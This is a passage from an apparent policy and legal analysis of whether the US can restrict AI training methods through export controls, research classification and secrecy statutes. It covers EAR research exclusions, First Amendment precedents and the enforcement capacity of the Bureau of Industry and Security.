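People who think such a rule can be drafted can answer that it doesn't need a complete list. Cremean wants narrow entries with short-term goals, only for sectors where a technology's military uses outweigh its civilian ones. Her model is the control on satellite-image software, which could help an adversary find American forces almost anywhere and, combined with long-range missiles, strike them. She treats that control as still in force, although BIS's table shows that it expired nearly three years before her article appeared. She would also consider protecting highly technical breakthroughs that other countries are unlikely to have made. Once a technology has spread, she would drop the control and try to dominate the market instead.

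Her article supports a handful of entries at most, since it also concludes that most controls on AI software are likely to be ineffective most of the time. Its better idea for algorithmic knowledge is to regulate an activity instead of a product, because AI changes its form and function so often. The ENFORCE Act would have allowed this through its power over Americans' activities. BIS could forbid Americans to help certain Chinese labs train large models, whatever techniques the help involved. It would have to define "help" and specify the labs, but neither definition would become outdated when someone found a better training method. The rule would not stop a lab from selling its methods to anyone else.

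China's draft catalogue also shows that a government can describe AI techniques in a rule if it accepts imprecise criteria, such as identifying a method by the size of the model it produced.

Advocates can also plan for entries to go out of date. Ordinary entries can stay on the list for a long time. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) dropped a group of industrial fluids because, over two decades, countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement had learned to make them or obtained the expertise. In the holding category, by contrast, BIS can add an item as soon as the Defense and State Departments agree, and it takes comments afterwards. The control ends after a year unless BIS renews it.

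An entry in the holding category can be as specific as a model number. In November 2015 BIS used the category to control XBS Epoxy, a material that hides sensitive components from X-ray imaging. The entry was due to expire a year later. BIS could name a single lab's training method in the same way, and the control might lapse at about the time competitors caught up.

Publishing an entry has a serious drawback when the item is an idea, because a description of a training method clear enough for labs to obey may also be clear enough for a rival to copy. An entry can name an epoxy without revealing how to make it, but the core of the Chinchilla result fits in one sentence, so an entry that described it properly would have given it away. Vaguer wording would protect the secret but leave other labs unsure whether they needed a licence.

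BIS could avoid this by privately sending an "is informed" letter to each of the few labs that use the technique, calling it by whatever name the lab uses. The letter requires no general definition, and a competitor would learn nothing from it unless it leaked. As long as a handful of companies hold the most valuable methods, this is the best answer to the drafting problem. But BIS can send a letter only if it knows the technique exists, and a lab that discovered the same method a week later could export it freely until it received its own letter.

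Private letters are much less useful to supporters of a secrecy statute, because the statute would bind everyone in the country. A professor in Ohio who discovers the same method cannot obey a rule that officials have described to only three companies.

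## How much research is exempt?

Export control might not affect a university professor's work, because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover most research that scientists intend to publish. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* lists exclusions including published information, the results of fundamental research, and material taught in university catalogue courses.

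An exclusion is broader than a licence exception, which lets some exporters send a listed item to some places on certain conditions. If a training method is outside the EAR altogether, it doesn't matter whether BIS has listed it. The EAR separately restricts some activities by Americans, such as helping certain foreign military intelligence services, even if the information involved is public.

### What counts as published

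The Code of Federal Regulations, in *§ 734.7 Published*, treats unclassified technology or software as published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It gives five examples:

1. subscriptions that anyone may buy
2. libraries and other collections open to the public
3. unlimited distribution at a conference or meeting that the interested public can generally attend
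4. public distribution in any other form, including posting on a public website
5. sending a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or similar work to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, with the intention that it will become public if accepted

The fifth applies before anything is public. An author in Ohio can send a draft to a co-author in Beijing without a licence, even if a journal later rejects it. The other four don't require peer review or anyone's approval, so a blog post qualifies.

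### What counts as fundamental research

The second exclusion covers the months that researchers often spend on a method before they have a draft to send anyone. BIS's section 734.8 defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community". The researchers must intend to publish, and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Under these conditions, a professor can explain a half-finished method to a Chinese doctoral student without a licence. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that it doesn't matter whether a journal ever accepts the work.

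The exclusion covers the results of research but not all of its inputs. For example, the EAR still applies to secret training code that a company lends to a university.

Some kinds of review before publication don't end the exemption. A sponsor may check that a paper won't damage its patent rights, as long as any delay is temporary, and that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal proprietary information the sponsor provided. Federal agencies and federally funded research centres may review their own scientists' work. But if a sponsor can block results because they are valuable or sensitive, the researchers aren't free to publish and the exemption ends. The exemption returns when the restriction expires or the sponsor lifts it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL) tells its researchers that they also lose the exemption if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members.

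A company's own research can be exempt. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) covered corporate research in a separate paragraph, which treated it as fundamental once the scientists were free to publish without restriction or delay for proprietary reasons. BIS rewrote the section in 2016, and the current text applies the same test to every employer. If a company decides to keep a result proprietary, the EAR covers it from then on.

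Most unpublished work at the leading AI labs would probably fail the test. Researchers aren't free to publish if a manager must first decide whether each result is too valuable to share. The exception for sponsor review doesn't help, because it covers only review to protect information the sponsor supplied, not what the researchers discovered.

### One method in five situations

Suppose BIS has listed the secret data order that lets a lab train models with 30% less compute, and requires a licence for China. The result depends on what the people who know the method have done with it:

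1. **The lab keeps it secret.** The EAR covers the method. The lab needs a licence to send it to Shanghai, or to explain it to a Chinese engineer on a work visa in San Francisco.

2. **The lab describes it in a preprint.** Once the preprint is online, the description is outside the EAR and anyone may discuss it with anyone. Any practical tricks that the authors left out stay under control while the lab keeps them secret.

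3. **The lab releases the code.** Posting the code on a public website has the same effect. If the lab instead gives the code to a few partners who promise not to pass it on, it has not published it.

4. **An engineer discusses it at a conference.** A talk that the interested public can attend frees whatever the engineer reveals in it. A talk at an invitation-only workshop does not. If the engineer gives a Chinese colleague further unpublished details over dinner, that conversation may need a licence.

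5. **A university develops it under a defence grant that lets the Pentagon block publication.** The EAR covers the method while the restriction lasts, so the professor may need a licence to explain it to a Chinese student. The method becomes exempt when the Pentagon clears it for publication without restriction.

The professor in the last case might publish without permission. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) included official answers to common questions, since replaced. One covered an Energy Department grant that required clearance. Under that answer, publishing the paper was not subject to the EAR, but an author who broke the grant's terms could face administrative, civil or criminal penalties under other laws.

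### Authors who want to publish

Export control alone cannot stop an author who is entitled to publish a method from doing so. It only stops the author from sharing the method selectively. A lab that can't email its method to a company in Shanghai may still post it on its website, where that company can read it.

The gap left by the exclusions for published research is smaller than it looks for a government that wants to keep its lead over a rival. A lab that has spent millions of dollars on a method rarely wants to give it to all its competitors, so a control on private sales and sharing with foreign staff covers the transfers it is most likely to make. But labs do sometimes publish their best ideas. Even if BIS had listed the transformer and the Chinchilla result in advance, the exclusions would have allowed labs to publish them.

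The gap is much more serious for people who fear misuse. The exclusions even put cautious labs at a disadvantage, because a lab that withholds a listed method that seems dangerous must check the nationality of the staff who see it, while a lab that posts the same method online has no further duties under the EAR.

### Could BIS narrow the exclusions?

BIS says Part 734, which contains both exclusions, shows how far the agency has used its legal authority, not how far that authority extends. BIS could therefore try to narrow the exclusions by regulation, as it has for two other kinds of information.

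The older case is encryption software, which stays under the EAR after publication unless it meets special criteria, mainly about notifying the government. A printed book of encryption source code is outside the EAR, but the same code on a disk may not be. The other case is firearms. Since 2020, a file posted online for making certain guns has stayed under the EAR if it is ready to load into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

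BIS could copy the firearms rule by keeping export controls on complete, ready-to-run training code even after someone posts it, while exempting papers. This would suit a complete training pipeline, which few people could reproduce quickly from a description, but it would not restrict an idea as short as the Chinchilla result.

Mark and Scher propose requiring government approval before publication, which would go much further. Only this kind of restriction would deal with an author who wants to publish a dangerous idea.

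Voluntary government review before publication needs no new rule. Under section 734.8, research that authors choose to submit for review still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with the review. A lab could show officials a draft and delete a dangerous passage without bringing the rest of the paper under export control. This would only help with labs that were already willing to be careful.

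A compulsory rule meant to control the most valuable methods would burden the wrong people. The leading labs already keep most of those methods secret, so they don't depend on the exclusions. Universities and nonprofits such as the Allen Institute for AI do. A professor would have to check each paper against entries that even large companies might struggle to interpret, then wait for permission to publish while a team in Zurich could publish the same result. If BIS also narrowed the fundamental research exclusion, the professor would have to check students' nationalities before showing them the work. Courts might reject any such rule as a prior restraint on speech.

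These objections are weaker against a narrow exception for ready-to-use code for attacking computer systems. Such code, like a printable gun file, lets someone do harm without understanding how it works. But defenders would need an exemption, like the one for intrusion software.

### Directive 189

When the government pays for research, it can set conditions before the work begins. Since 1985, its policy for federally funded basic research has been to either classify the work or leave it unrestricted.

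The policy came out of a dispute over Soviet spying. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by the National Academy of Sciences, chaired by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The Corson report found that a significant amount of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), summarised this finding.

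The directive states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control, agencies must use classification. They should decide whether to classify the work before awarding a grant, and review their grants periodically. They may not restrict unclassified fundamental research in any other way, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

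Scientists disagreed about how much the directive protected them. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985), in *Physics Today*, called it a milestone. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that it contained a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes does leave room for export control law. But the EAR's definition of fundamental research closely follows the directive's, so an unrestricted federal project is normally outside the EAR too. In a later Pentagon memo quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Under Secretary Ashton Carter wrote that when control is necessary, "classification is the only appropriate mechanism".

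To classify a result, an official must also satisfy the executive order on classification. President Obama's version, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*, requires the information to belong to one of the order's categories, in addition to meeting the tests of government control and likely damage to national security. It also bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

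A federally funded method for breaking codes would probably count as "clearly" related to national security. A better way to order the training data for general models is harder to judge. An official could argue that it would improve a rival's military AI, but that argument would apply to almost any advance in computing, and "clearly" should require a closer connection.

### Controlled unclassified information

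Controlled unclassified information is a category between open and classified research. A 2010 executive order created a common system for handling this information, which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or allows agencies to protect. Export-controlled information is one type. People who handle controlled unclassified information don't need a security clearance, but they need a lawful government purpose for having it, must store it on secure systems and must follow any limits on sharing, which can exclude foreigners.

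An agency that funds AI research might prefer this to classification, because a university could take part without building a secure facility or getting security clearances for its students. But the agency needs a legal basis to use the label, and can't use it just because a result seems sensitive. Directive 189 rules out such controls on unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for them.

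The label can also have a larger effect than the agency intended. If researchers accept limits on publication or on foreign team members, their work no longer qualifies as fundamental research. The EAR then applies to their unpublished results, and any method on the control list may need a licence.

### What the Genesis Mission requires

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, the largest recent test of this policy in AI, in November 2025. *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), his executive order, describes it as comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Energy Department to build a platform for training AI models and agents on federal scientific data. The department must vet users, follow classification rules and make outside partners comply with export controls. By July 2026, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion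 across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026).

The programme's grants are much more open than the Manhattan Project was. In March 2026, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026) invited applications for about $294 million. All proposed work must be "research of which results may be published in scholarly literature", and the department expects recipients to make their results public. Applications may not contain Restricted Data or a lower category of protected nuclear information.

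Researchers don't have to be American citizens or permanent residents. According to the Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026), foreign institutions may join a team but not lead one, and applicants should show that a foreign partner has abilities no potential American partner has. The department bars anyone taking part in what US law calls a malign foreign talent recruitment programme, such as one that rewards researchers for passing on unpublished results without permission.

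The funding call also includes a reminder of applicants' "moral and legal obligations" to comply with export controls. This reminder does not remove their exemption, because under section 734.8 a general reference to export law is not a specific national security restriction.

Some knowledge from the programme may still fall under the EAR. The larger teams must include a company, which may bring secret code that remains controlled even if the team publishes its results. Recipients may also ask the department to treat some commercially valuable results as "Protected Data", which it can withhold from the public, usually for up to five years but sometimes longer. If a company used this protection to keep a new training method secret, the method would be proprietary and the EAR would cover it.

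Many of the projects use AI to study subjects such as fusion, materials and manufacturing, so they may produce little algorithmic knowledge. The department is still expanding the programme, and in October it announced $159 million in awards for the larger teams (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*).

### Should agencies classify more AI research?

Supporters of classification can point out that it closes the publication gap. Section 734.7 covers only unclassified information, so posting a classified method doesn't exempt it from export controls. An agency can also announce the restriction before researchers accept its funding, which is much fairer than taking a discovery from a private inventor. The Energy Department's national laboratories already have cleared staff and secure computers.

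They can also argue that the Corson report is out of date. Directive 189 itself warned that "a more significant problem may well develop" as the government, universities and industry worked more closely together. The Genesis Mission makes such partnerships a condition of funding. A training method is also far easier to copy and use than most of the physics that worried officials in the 1980s.

The main objection is that the government funds only a small part of the most important work, since companies develop nearly all the notable models. Ordinary classification does not cover research that a private lab paid for itself, so if an agency classified a university's method, a private lab could discover the same method a month later and publish it.

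Agencies would also have to guess which projects would produce something dangerous. Under the directive, they should decide before the award, but they could hardly tell from a proposal to study the order of training data whether the work would save 1% of compute or 30%. If an agency waited for the result, foreign students might already know the method, and a doctoral student might lose a thesis after years of work. Researchers who wanted to publish could avoid the risk by taking company money instead, and officials would then learn less about their work.

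These difficulties are much smaller when an agency commissions research for a particular security purpose. If it asks a national laboratory to build an AI system that finds flaws in the software of foreign weapons, everyone knows the reason for secrecy from the start and few researchers will expect to publish, so classifying the project makes sense. Classifying a university's work on general training methods would restrict many more people, and would protect the secret only until a private lab discovered the same methods.

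## Does the US Constitution allow it?

An American professor who wanted to publish a controlled training method could challenge the control under the First Amendment, which bars Congress from "abridging the freedom of speech". The professor's chances would depend largely on whether the government banned publication outright, required authors to apply for permission, or prosecuted them after publication. Judges are most hostile to an outright ban, the clearest form of what lawyers call a prior restraint.

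### What the government has to prove

In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that judges had used to shut down a newspaper, but it said the government could stop someone from publishing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. Forty years later, the Nixon administration asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Court ruled for the newspapers, six to three.

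The test lawyers usually quote comes from Justice Potter Stewart's opinion in that case. The government must prove that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Mark and Scher treat this as the Court's standard, but only one other justice signed Stewart's opinion. The majority agreed that the government had failed to justify a ban, but not on what would have justified one.

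A licensing scheme is a prior restraint too, since nobody may speak until an official agrees. Courts sometimes accept one if the law keeps the official's power within strict limits. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that approved films, and the Supreme Court set three conditions:

- The board may hold up a film only for a short, fixed period.
- A court must be able to review the decision quickly.
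- The board must go to court itself and prove that it has good reason to stop the film.

Prosecution after publication is easier to defend, because the author has already spoken and a jury can judge the actual words. Justice Byron White, who voted for the newspapers in 1971, wrote that he could uphold criminal convictions on facts that would not justify a ban. But prosecution does little to stop a dangerous idea from spreading, because anyone who wants the paper can read it before the trial.

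### The hydrogen bomb article

*United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, is the fullest defence of a publication ban by an American judge. In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, asked the Energy Department to check the accuracy of an article by Howard Morland, a freelance writer, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Officials replied that much of it was Restricted Data, which is classified from the moment it is created, and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued. In March Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts.

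Warren didn't think Morland had written a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He cited French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about chain reactions, which nobody noticed for about a year. The magazine's lawyers said other countries would get the bomb eventually, and Warren answered that how soon they got it could be very important. He weighed the risk of violating the editors' rights by wrongly stopping the article against the risk of helping to bring about a nuclear war by wrongly allowing it.

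A lawyer defending a ban on an AI paper could borrow much of this reasoning. The Chinchilla result also corrected a simple but costly mistake that other developers had made. But Warren was dealing with a weapon whose effects everyone knew, and he called Congress's statute on this specific information a "most vital difference" from the Pentagon Papers case, though he added that the danger would have justified an order even without the statute.

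The decision is weak precedent because a trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other judges, and no appeals court ruled on this one. The government dropped the case after a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter revealing much of the same information. *The Progressive* ran Morland's article as its cover story that November.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

In 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised that it was unconstitutional to use the arms export rules to stop private scientists from disclosing ideas about cryptography. The State Department kept the controls despite this advice, and in the early 1990s it still treated encryption software as a munition, because foreign armies and terrorists could use it to hide their messages from American intelligence.

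Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, invented an encryption system called Snuffle. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish a paper about it, its source code (fewer than four printed pages), and instructions in English. The department said he needed one for all three, and dropped the requirement for the paper only after he sued.

In December 1996 President Clinton transferred export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department. The department's rules already exempted printed code but not electronic code, so Bernstein still needed a licence to put Snuffle on a website open to foreigners.

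Bernstein won by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999). Judge Betty Fletcher wrote that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code is different because it can control a computer, but Fletcher replied that a text does not lose all protection because it also has a practical use. She found that the licensing scheme failed the *Freedman* conditions because the department could refer an application to the president, who had no deadline, and no court could review a refusal. She also warned that efforts to stop the flow of scientific ideas, as opposed to encryption products, would "strike deep into the heartland of the First Amendment".

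Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He pointed out that most people who obtain encryption code want to use it rather than read it, so he thought exporting it was more like handing over a tool than speaking.

Fletcher's opinion no longer has legal force because the Ninth Circuit withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000 the Commerce Department relaxed its rules, letting people post much encryption source code once they had notified the government. The larger group never ruled, and Bernstein was able to post his work. The government had not claimed that Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, so the judges never had to apply Stewart's test.

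The Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still binding, but only in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing code, but might need a licence for the electronic version.

The judges held unanimously that the First Amendment protects source code. They added that national security can outweigh that protection, but only if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce the harm. They sent the case back to a lower court to consider the relaxed rules, without deciding whether either version was constitutional.

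### A program that unlocked DVDs

The following year, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit (2001), whose rulings bind federal trial judges in New York, upheld a ban on distributing code. Eric Corley published a hacker magazine whose website offered DeCSS, a program that defeats the encryption on DVDs. Film studios sued him under a copyright law that bans distributing such tools.

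The judges agreed that code can be speech, even as the ones and zeros a computer runs, because some programmers can read them. But they upheld an order forbidding Corley to post DeCSS or knowingly link to it. They reasoned that a program can work at the click of a mouse, whereas a recipe does nothing until a cook understands it and acts on it. They compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it, which the government may ban, whatever the slogan says, because the key opens locks.

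The ban targeted what DeCSS did, not the information in its code, so the government had an easier test to meet. It had to show that the ban served a substantial interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. If the ban had targeted the information, the government would have had to show that it served a compelling interest in the least restrictive way.

### Research papers and training code

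Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms, because people write them, discuss them and teach them to students. A research paper is the clearest example. If officials classified a private researcher's paper and blocked its publication, Mark and Scher think this would be a classic prior restraint, and the government would need hard evidence to meet Stewart's test. In 2025, they thought no such evidence existed, because nobody had demonstrated an AI system causing destruction on the scale of a nuclear bomb.

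The secret data order that saves 30% of compute would probably fail the test. To harm the United States, a foreign lab would have to read the paper, train a better model and then use it for something dangerous. That could take months and might never happen, so the damage is hard to call direct or immediate. Officials would have a better case for blocking a paper on breaking widely used encryption, the kind of work that alarmed the NSA in 2026, because attackers might be able to use it at once.

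Training code is both an explanation and a tool. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect it, though perhaps less strongly at companies than at universities. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning gives little support for that distinction, because company engineers also use code to exchange ideas.

The government would rely on *Corley*, but anyone with a home computer could run DeCSS, while a complete training pipeline for a leading model needs thousands of chips to run. A short program that removes the safety training from a model anyone can download is much closer to DeCSS, and a court would be more likely to let the government restrict it.

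The purpose of the control could also count against it. The *Corley* judges accepted the ban because it had nothing to do with what a programmer might learn from DeCSS. People who want to control algorithmic knowledge usually want to stop rivals from learning it, so a court could well apply the stricter test. Judges may also avoid the question. In 2016, the Fifth Circuit let the State Department keep restricting online files for 3D-printed guns during a lawsuit, without deciding whether the files were protected speech.

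A licence requirement for publishing would need better procedures than export controls have now. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary judicial review of government agencies, which is similar to one of the flaws Fletcher found in 1999. BIS mostly avoids the problem by excluding published information from its rules. The Harvard Law Review essay describes this exclusion as codifying First Amendment values.

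Defenders of broad national security powers can cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). An American group wanted to teach peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations that the government had designated as terrorist. The Supreme Court upheld a law that made such teaching a crime, although the government had not shown that either organisation was about to attack the United States.

Mark and Scher use *Holder* to defend requiring government approval before a company releases a model. The decision would also help defend a rule against training the staff of named Chinese labs, though it concerned terrorist groups, which those labs are not. It would be much less useful for defending a ban on publishing, because the Court considered support given directly to particular foreign organisations and stressed that Americans could still speak independently about them.

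### Model weights

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because people don't communicate by reading billions of numbers. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, agrees. He argues that weights don't become speech merely by conveying information about how a model works. He borrows an example from Orin Kerr, another law professor: handing someone a padlock may be the best way to teach them how it works, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein would allow exceptions, for instance if someone released weights to protest AI regulation. Even then, he thinks the government could win if its reasons had nothing to do with suppressing the protest.

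Mark and Scher support their view by comparing weights to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. They say the Ninth Circuit refused to protect object code, but Fletcher expressed no opinion on it, and the Second Circuit later said it could be speech. The comparison may still persuade a judge, but the precedent for it is weaker than they suggest.

Other writers think the First Amendment protects AI models more broadly. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that it limits the government's power to restrict the publication of open models. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, relies on the public's right to receive information and on developers' right to make editorial choices, such as which training data to use. The Supreme Court recognised a similar editorial right for social media companies in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barthold defends what models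 write, so the argument would be more useful against an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 than against a control on an unpublished training method.

If Mark and Scher are right, the Constitution gives the government the most freedom to restrict model weights, which are easier to guard than ideas, and the least freedom to restrict published methods.

### A conversation between colleagues

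If an engineer in San Francisco wants to explain an unpublished method to a Chinese colleague, their employer can forbid the conversation, because the First Amendment applies to governments, not private companies. But if the employer allows it and BIS requires a licence, the government is restricting speech. Fletcher noted that the encryption rules covered spoken exchanges with foreigners inside the United States, and thought they could limit free speech at home and abroad.

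Courts have nonetheless accepted some export controls on private technical help. *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978) concerned an American company that had helped a French rocket firm. The Ninth Circuit said the government could control information about making weapons, but interpreted the rule as covering only information directly related to weapons. In 2012 the same court rejected a free speech challenge from Chi Mak, an engineer convicted of trying to send naval technology to China.

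The government therefore has a stronger constitutional case for restricting an engineer's private explanation to a foreigner than for blocking the publication of a paper, even if both use the same words. But the *Edler* decision gives less support for controlling a method that improves every chatbot than for controlling one designed for weapons or hacking.

### People who agree to secrecy

Congress could avoid some of these problems by restricting only people who have promised to keep secrets. The main precedent is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had agreed to let the agency review anything he wrote about it before publication. He published a book on the fall of Saigon without submitting it first. The Supreme Court made him give up his profits, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

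A statute could apply the same principle to AI engineers who work on government contracts or see government secrets. A lab might accept such terms in return for money or for intelligence about hackers targeting its systems. The government could also buy rights in a method. The House Committee on Government Operations quoted an order by President Carter that barred officials from classifying private research until the government acquired a property interest in it. The order made an exception for research that revealed secrets the government had already shared with the developer.

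Secrecy agreements have to be voluntary. Snepp chose to join the CIA and learned its secrets there, whereas engineers at an AI lab learn most of theirs from one another. If Congress made everyone at a leading lab sign a secrecy agreement or lose their job, employees could argue that they had no real choice. Government funding doesn't necessarily make restrictions on publishing constitutional either. In 1991 a federal judge struck down a contract clause that required Stanford researchers to get government approval before publishing preliminary results on an artificial heart.

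A statute that applied only to cleared staff and contractors would probably have a better chance in court than one that classified every discovery of a certain kind as soon as anyone made it. But an outside professor could still discover and publish a method that the statute required staff and contractors to keep secret.

### Questions no court has settled

The Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make a private person's discovery secret from birth. The House committee found in 1980 that nobody had tested the Invention Secrecy Act under the First Amendment either. For AI, the main open questions are:

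- whether model weights are speech
- whether BIS may require a licence to explain a general training method to a foreign colleague
- whether harm from a future AI system can ever be "immediate" enough to justify stopping a paper

A court might have answered some of the constitutional questions in the lawsuit over the June 2026 order, but the case ended without a ruling. Large labs may prefer not to sue a government whose cooperation they need. A professor or an independent developer has less to lose, and two academics, Bernstein and Junger, brought the encryption cases.

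## Can transfers of knowledge be detected and punished?

Even if the courts let BIS require a licence before an engineer explains a method to a foreign colleague, officials would still have to learn that the conversation took place, and customs inspections can't detect it.

### How techniques leak

In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in San Francisco on how outsiders might obtain AI companies' techniques. Twenty specialists in AI research and security took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. The researchers listed 44 routes in nine groups, drawing on the specialists' answers, published cases of theft and RAND's earlier work on model weights. Many are familiar, such as hacking, stolen passwords, bugged rooms, break-ins and tampered software from suppliers. Six were not in RAND's earlier work, and these matter for techniques mainly because people can reveal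 an idea by talking or by leaving it on a screen.

The specialists also rated how feasible each route would be for five classes of attacker. The weakest is one person with some security training, a few days and $1,000. The strongest is a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Routes that exploit people or careless procedures scored highly for all five. An amateur probably can't tap a lab's network, but may well find a talkative former employee. The participants worried most about human channels, including staff accidentally revealing secrets in a conference talk or a chat with friends.

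The ratings are 20 people's judgements of what attackers could do, not a count of real leaks. Still, they point to a limit of any licensing rule, which is that it mainly changes the behaviour of people who know about it and intend to obey. A hacker or a bribed employee is already breaking the law and won't apply for a licence. Someone who says too much at a party may not realise they have exported anything.

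### How many people enforce the rules

BIS has a budget of $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Its enforcement unit gets $122 million of that and has 299 positions. At the July 2026 budget hearing, Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, 2026). He asked for $301 million and 669 positions for the unit, and for 65 enforcement officials abroad instead of 25. BIS had 12 export control officers abroad in June 2025 (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). The request includes 290 more agents and would bring the whole bureau to 1,077 positions (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*).

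GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) counted 218 positions on BIS's licensing staff in fiscal year 2024, only one more than in 2013, although BIS had taken on firearms, new controls on Russia and far more scrutiny of China in between. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed. According to a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), the Commerce Department as a whole had since lost about a fifth of its staff, and BIS's licensing had slowed "to a trickle".

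The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in fiscal year 2023. BIS says this is well within the 90 days the law allows and close to the 2024 average. In CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey with 31 responses, 56% of respondents reported an average review of more than 180 days, though the sample leaned towards companies exporting semiconductor products.

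More officers abroad would help enforce controls on chips much more than controls on methods. In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries, nearly all of them after the goods had shipped. An officer can visit a warehouse and see whether a machine is still there, but could not tell from visiting a lab in Shanghai whether a former colleague in California had taught its engineers what order to put their training data in.

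### Licences for foreign employees

BIS handles few deemed export licences, which employers need before they release controlled technology to certain foreign staff in the United States. In 2020 it refused only three of 482 licence applications to release technology to Chinese nationals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2022). The low refusal rate doesn't prove that officials were lax, because companies may not apply in the cases BIS would refuse. CSET's *BIS Best Data Practices* explains that applying is slow and expensive, so companies rarely do it if they expect a refusal. An employer may instead give a foreign engineer other work, which the licensing figures don't record.

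The number was not much smaller two decades ago. In fiscal year 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licences for China, of which about 310 (40%) were for deemed exports. Recent figures are harder to find. In April 2024 the newest series on the bureau's statistics page ended in 2022, and the bureau's latest annual report gives only one total for licences of all kinds. In the US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 35% of the 20 companies that answered cited delays in deemed export licences, which made it harder to recruit foreign nationals.

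BIS looks for employers who should have applied for a licence, and in 2020 it made more than 658 visits to check companies' compliance with the deemed export rule (Export Compliance Daily, 2021). But when it restricted advanced chip technology in October 2022, it let American companies share much of that technology with Chinese staff in the United States without a licence. The Commerce Department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), warned in its *Management Alert* (2023) that this exemption could let technology reach China's military. The same office had earlier examined 76 of 17,801 ordinary licence approvals for China and judged that none broke the rules, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS can better minimize risk of unauthorized releases to China, report says*.

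### How three violations came to light

Cases about knowledge alone are rare. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* reports 65 criminal convictions and 53 administrative actions. More than two dozen of the convictions involved guns, ammunition or gun parts. Only two entries describe cases involving technology or data but no goods, and none mentions a deemed export. The largest administrative case involving technology, against the chip design company Cadence, also covered hardware and software.

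One of the two people convicted was Liming Li, a software engineer in California. According to the Justice Department, his employer's security staff caught him copying files from his work laptop to his own drive after the company dismissed him. Agents searched his home and found many more files, including source code for manufacturing software that he had planned to use at a Chinese company. In May 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Although the case involved an export of technology to China, he was convicted of possessing trade secrets.

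Intevac, a Californian maker of equipment for producing hard drives, paid a $115,000 penalty in 2014 for showing controlled technology to a Russian employee. The company had realised it needed a licence and applied for one, but didn't cut off the employee's access while it waited. It reported the violation itself.

The best-known academic case is that of John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee. He let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work on an Air Force drone project and took restricted data on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had told him the work was restricted. Federal agents examined his computer when he came back. He received a four-year prison sentence in 2009 under the stricter law on military technology.

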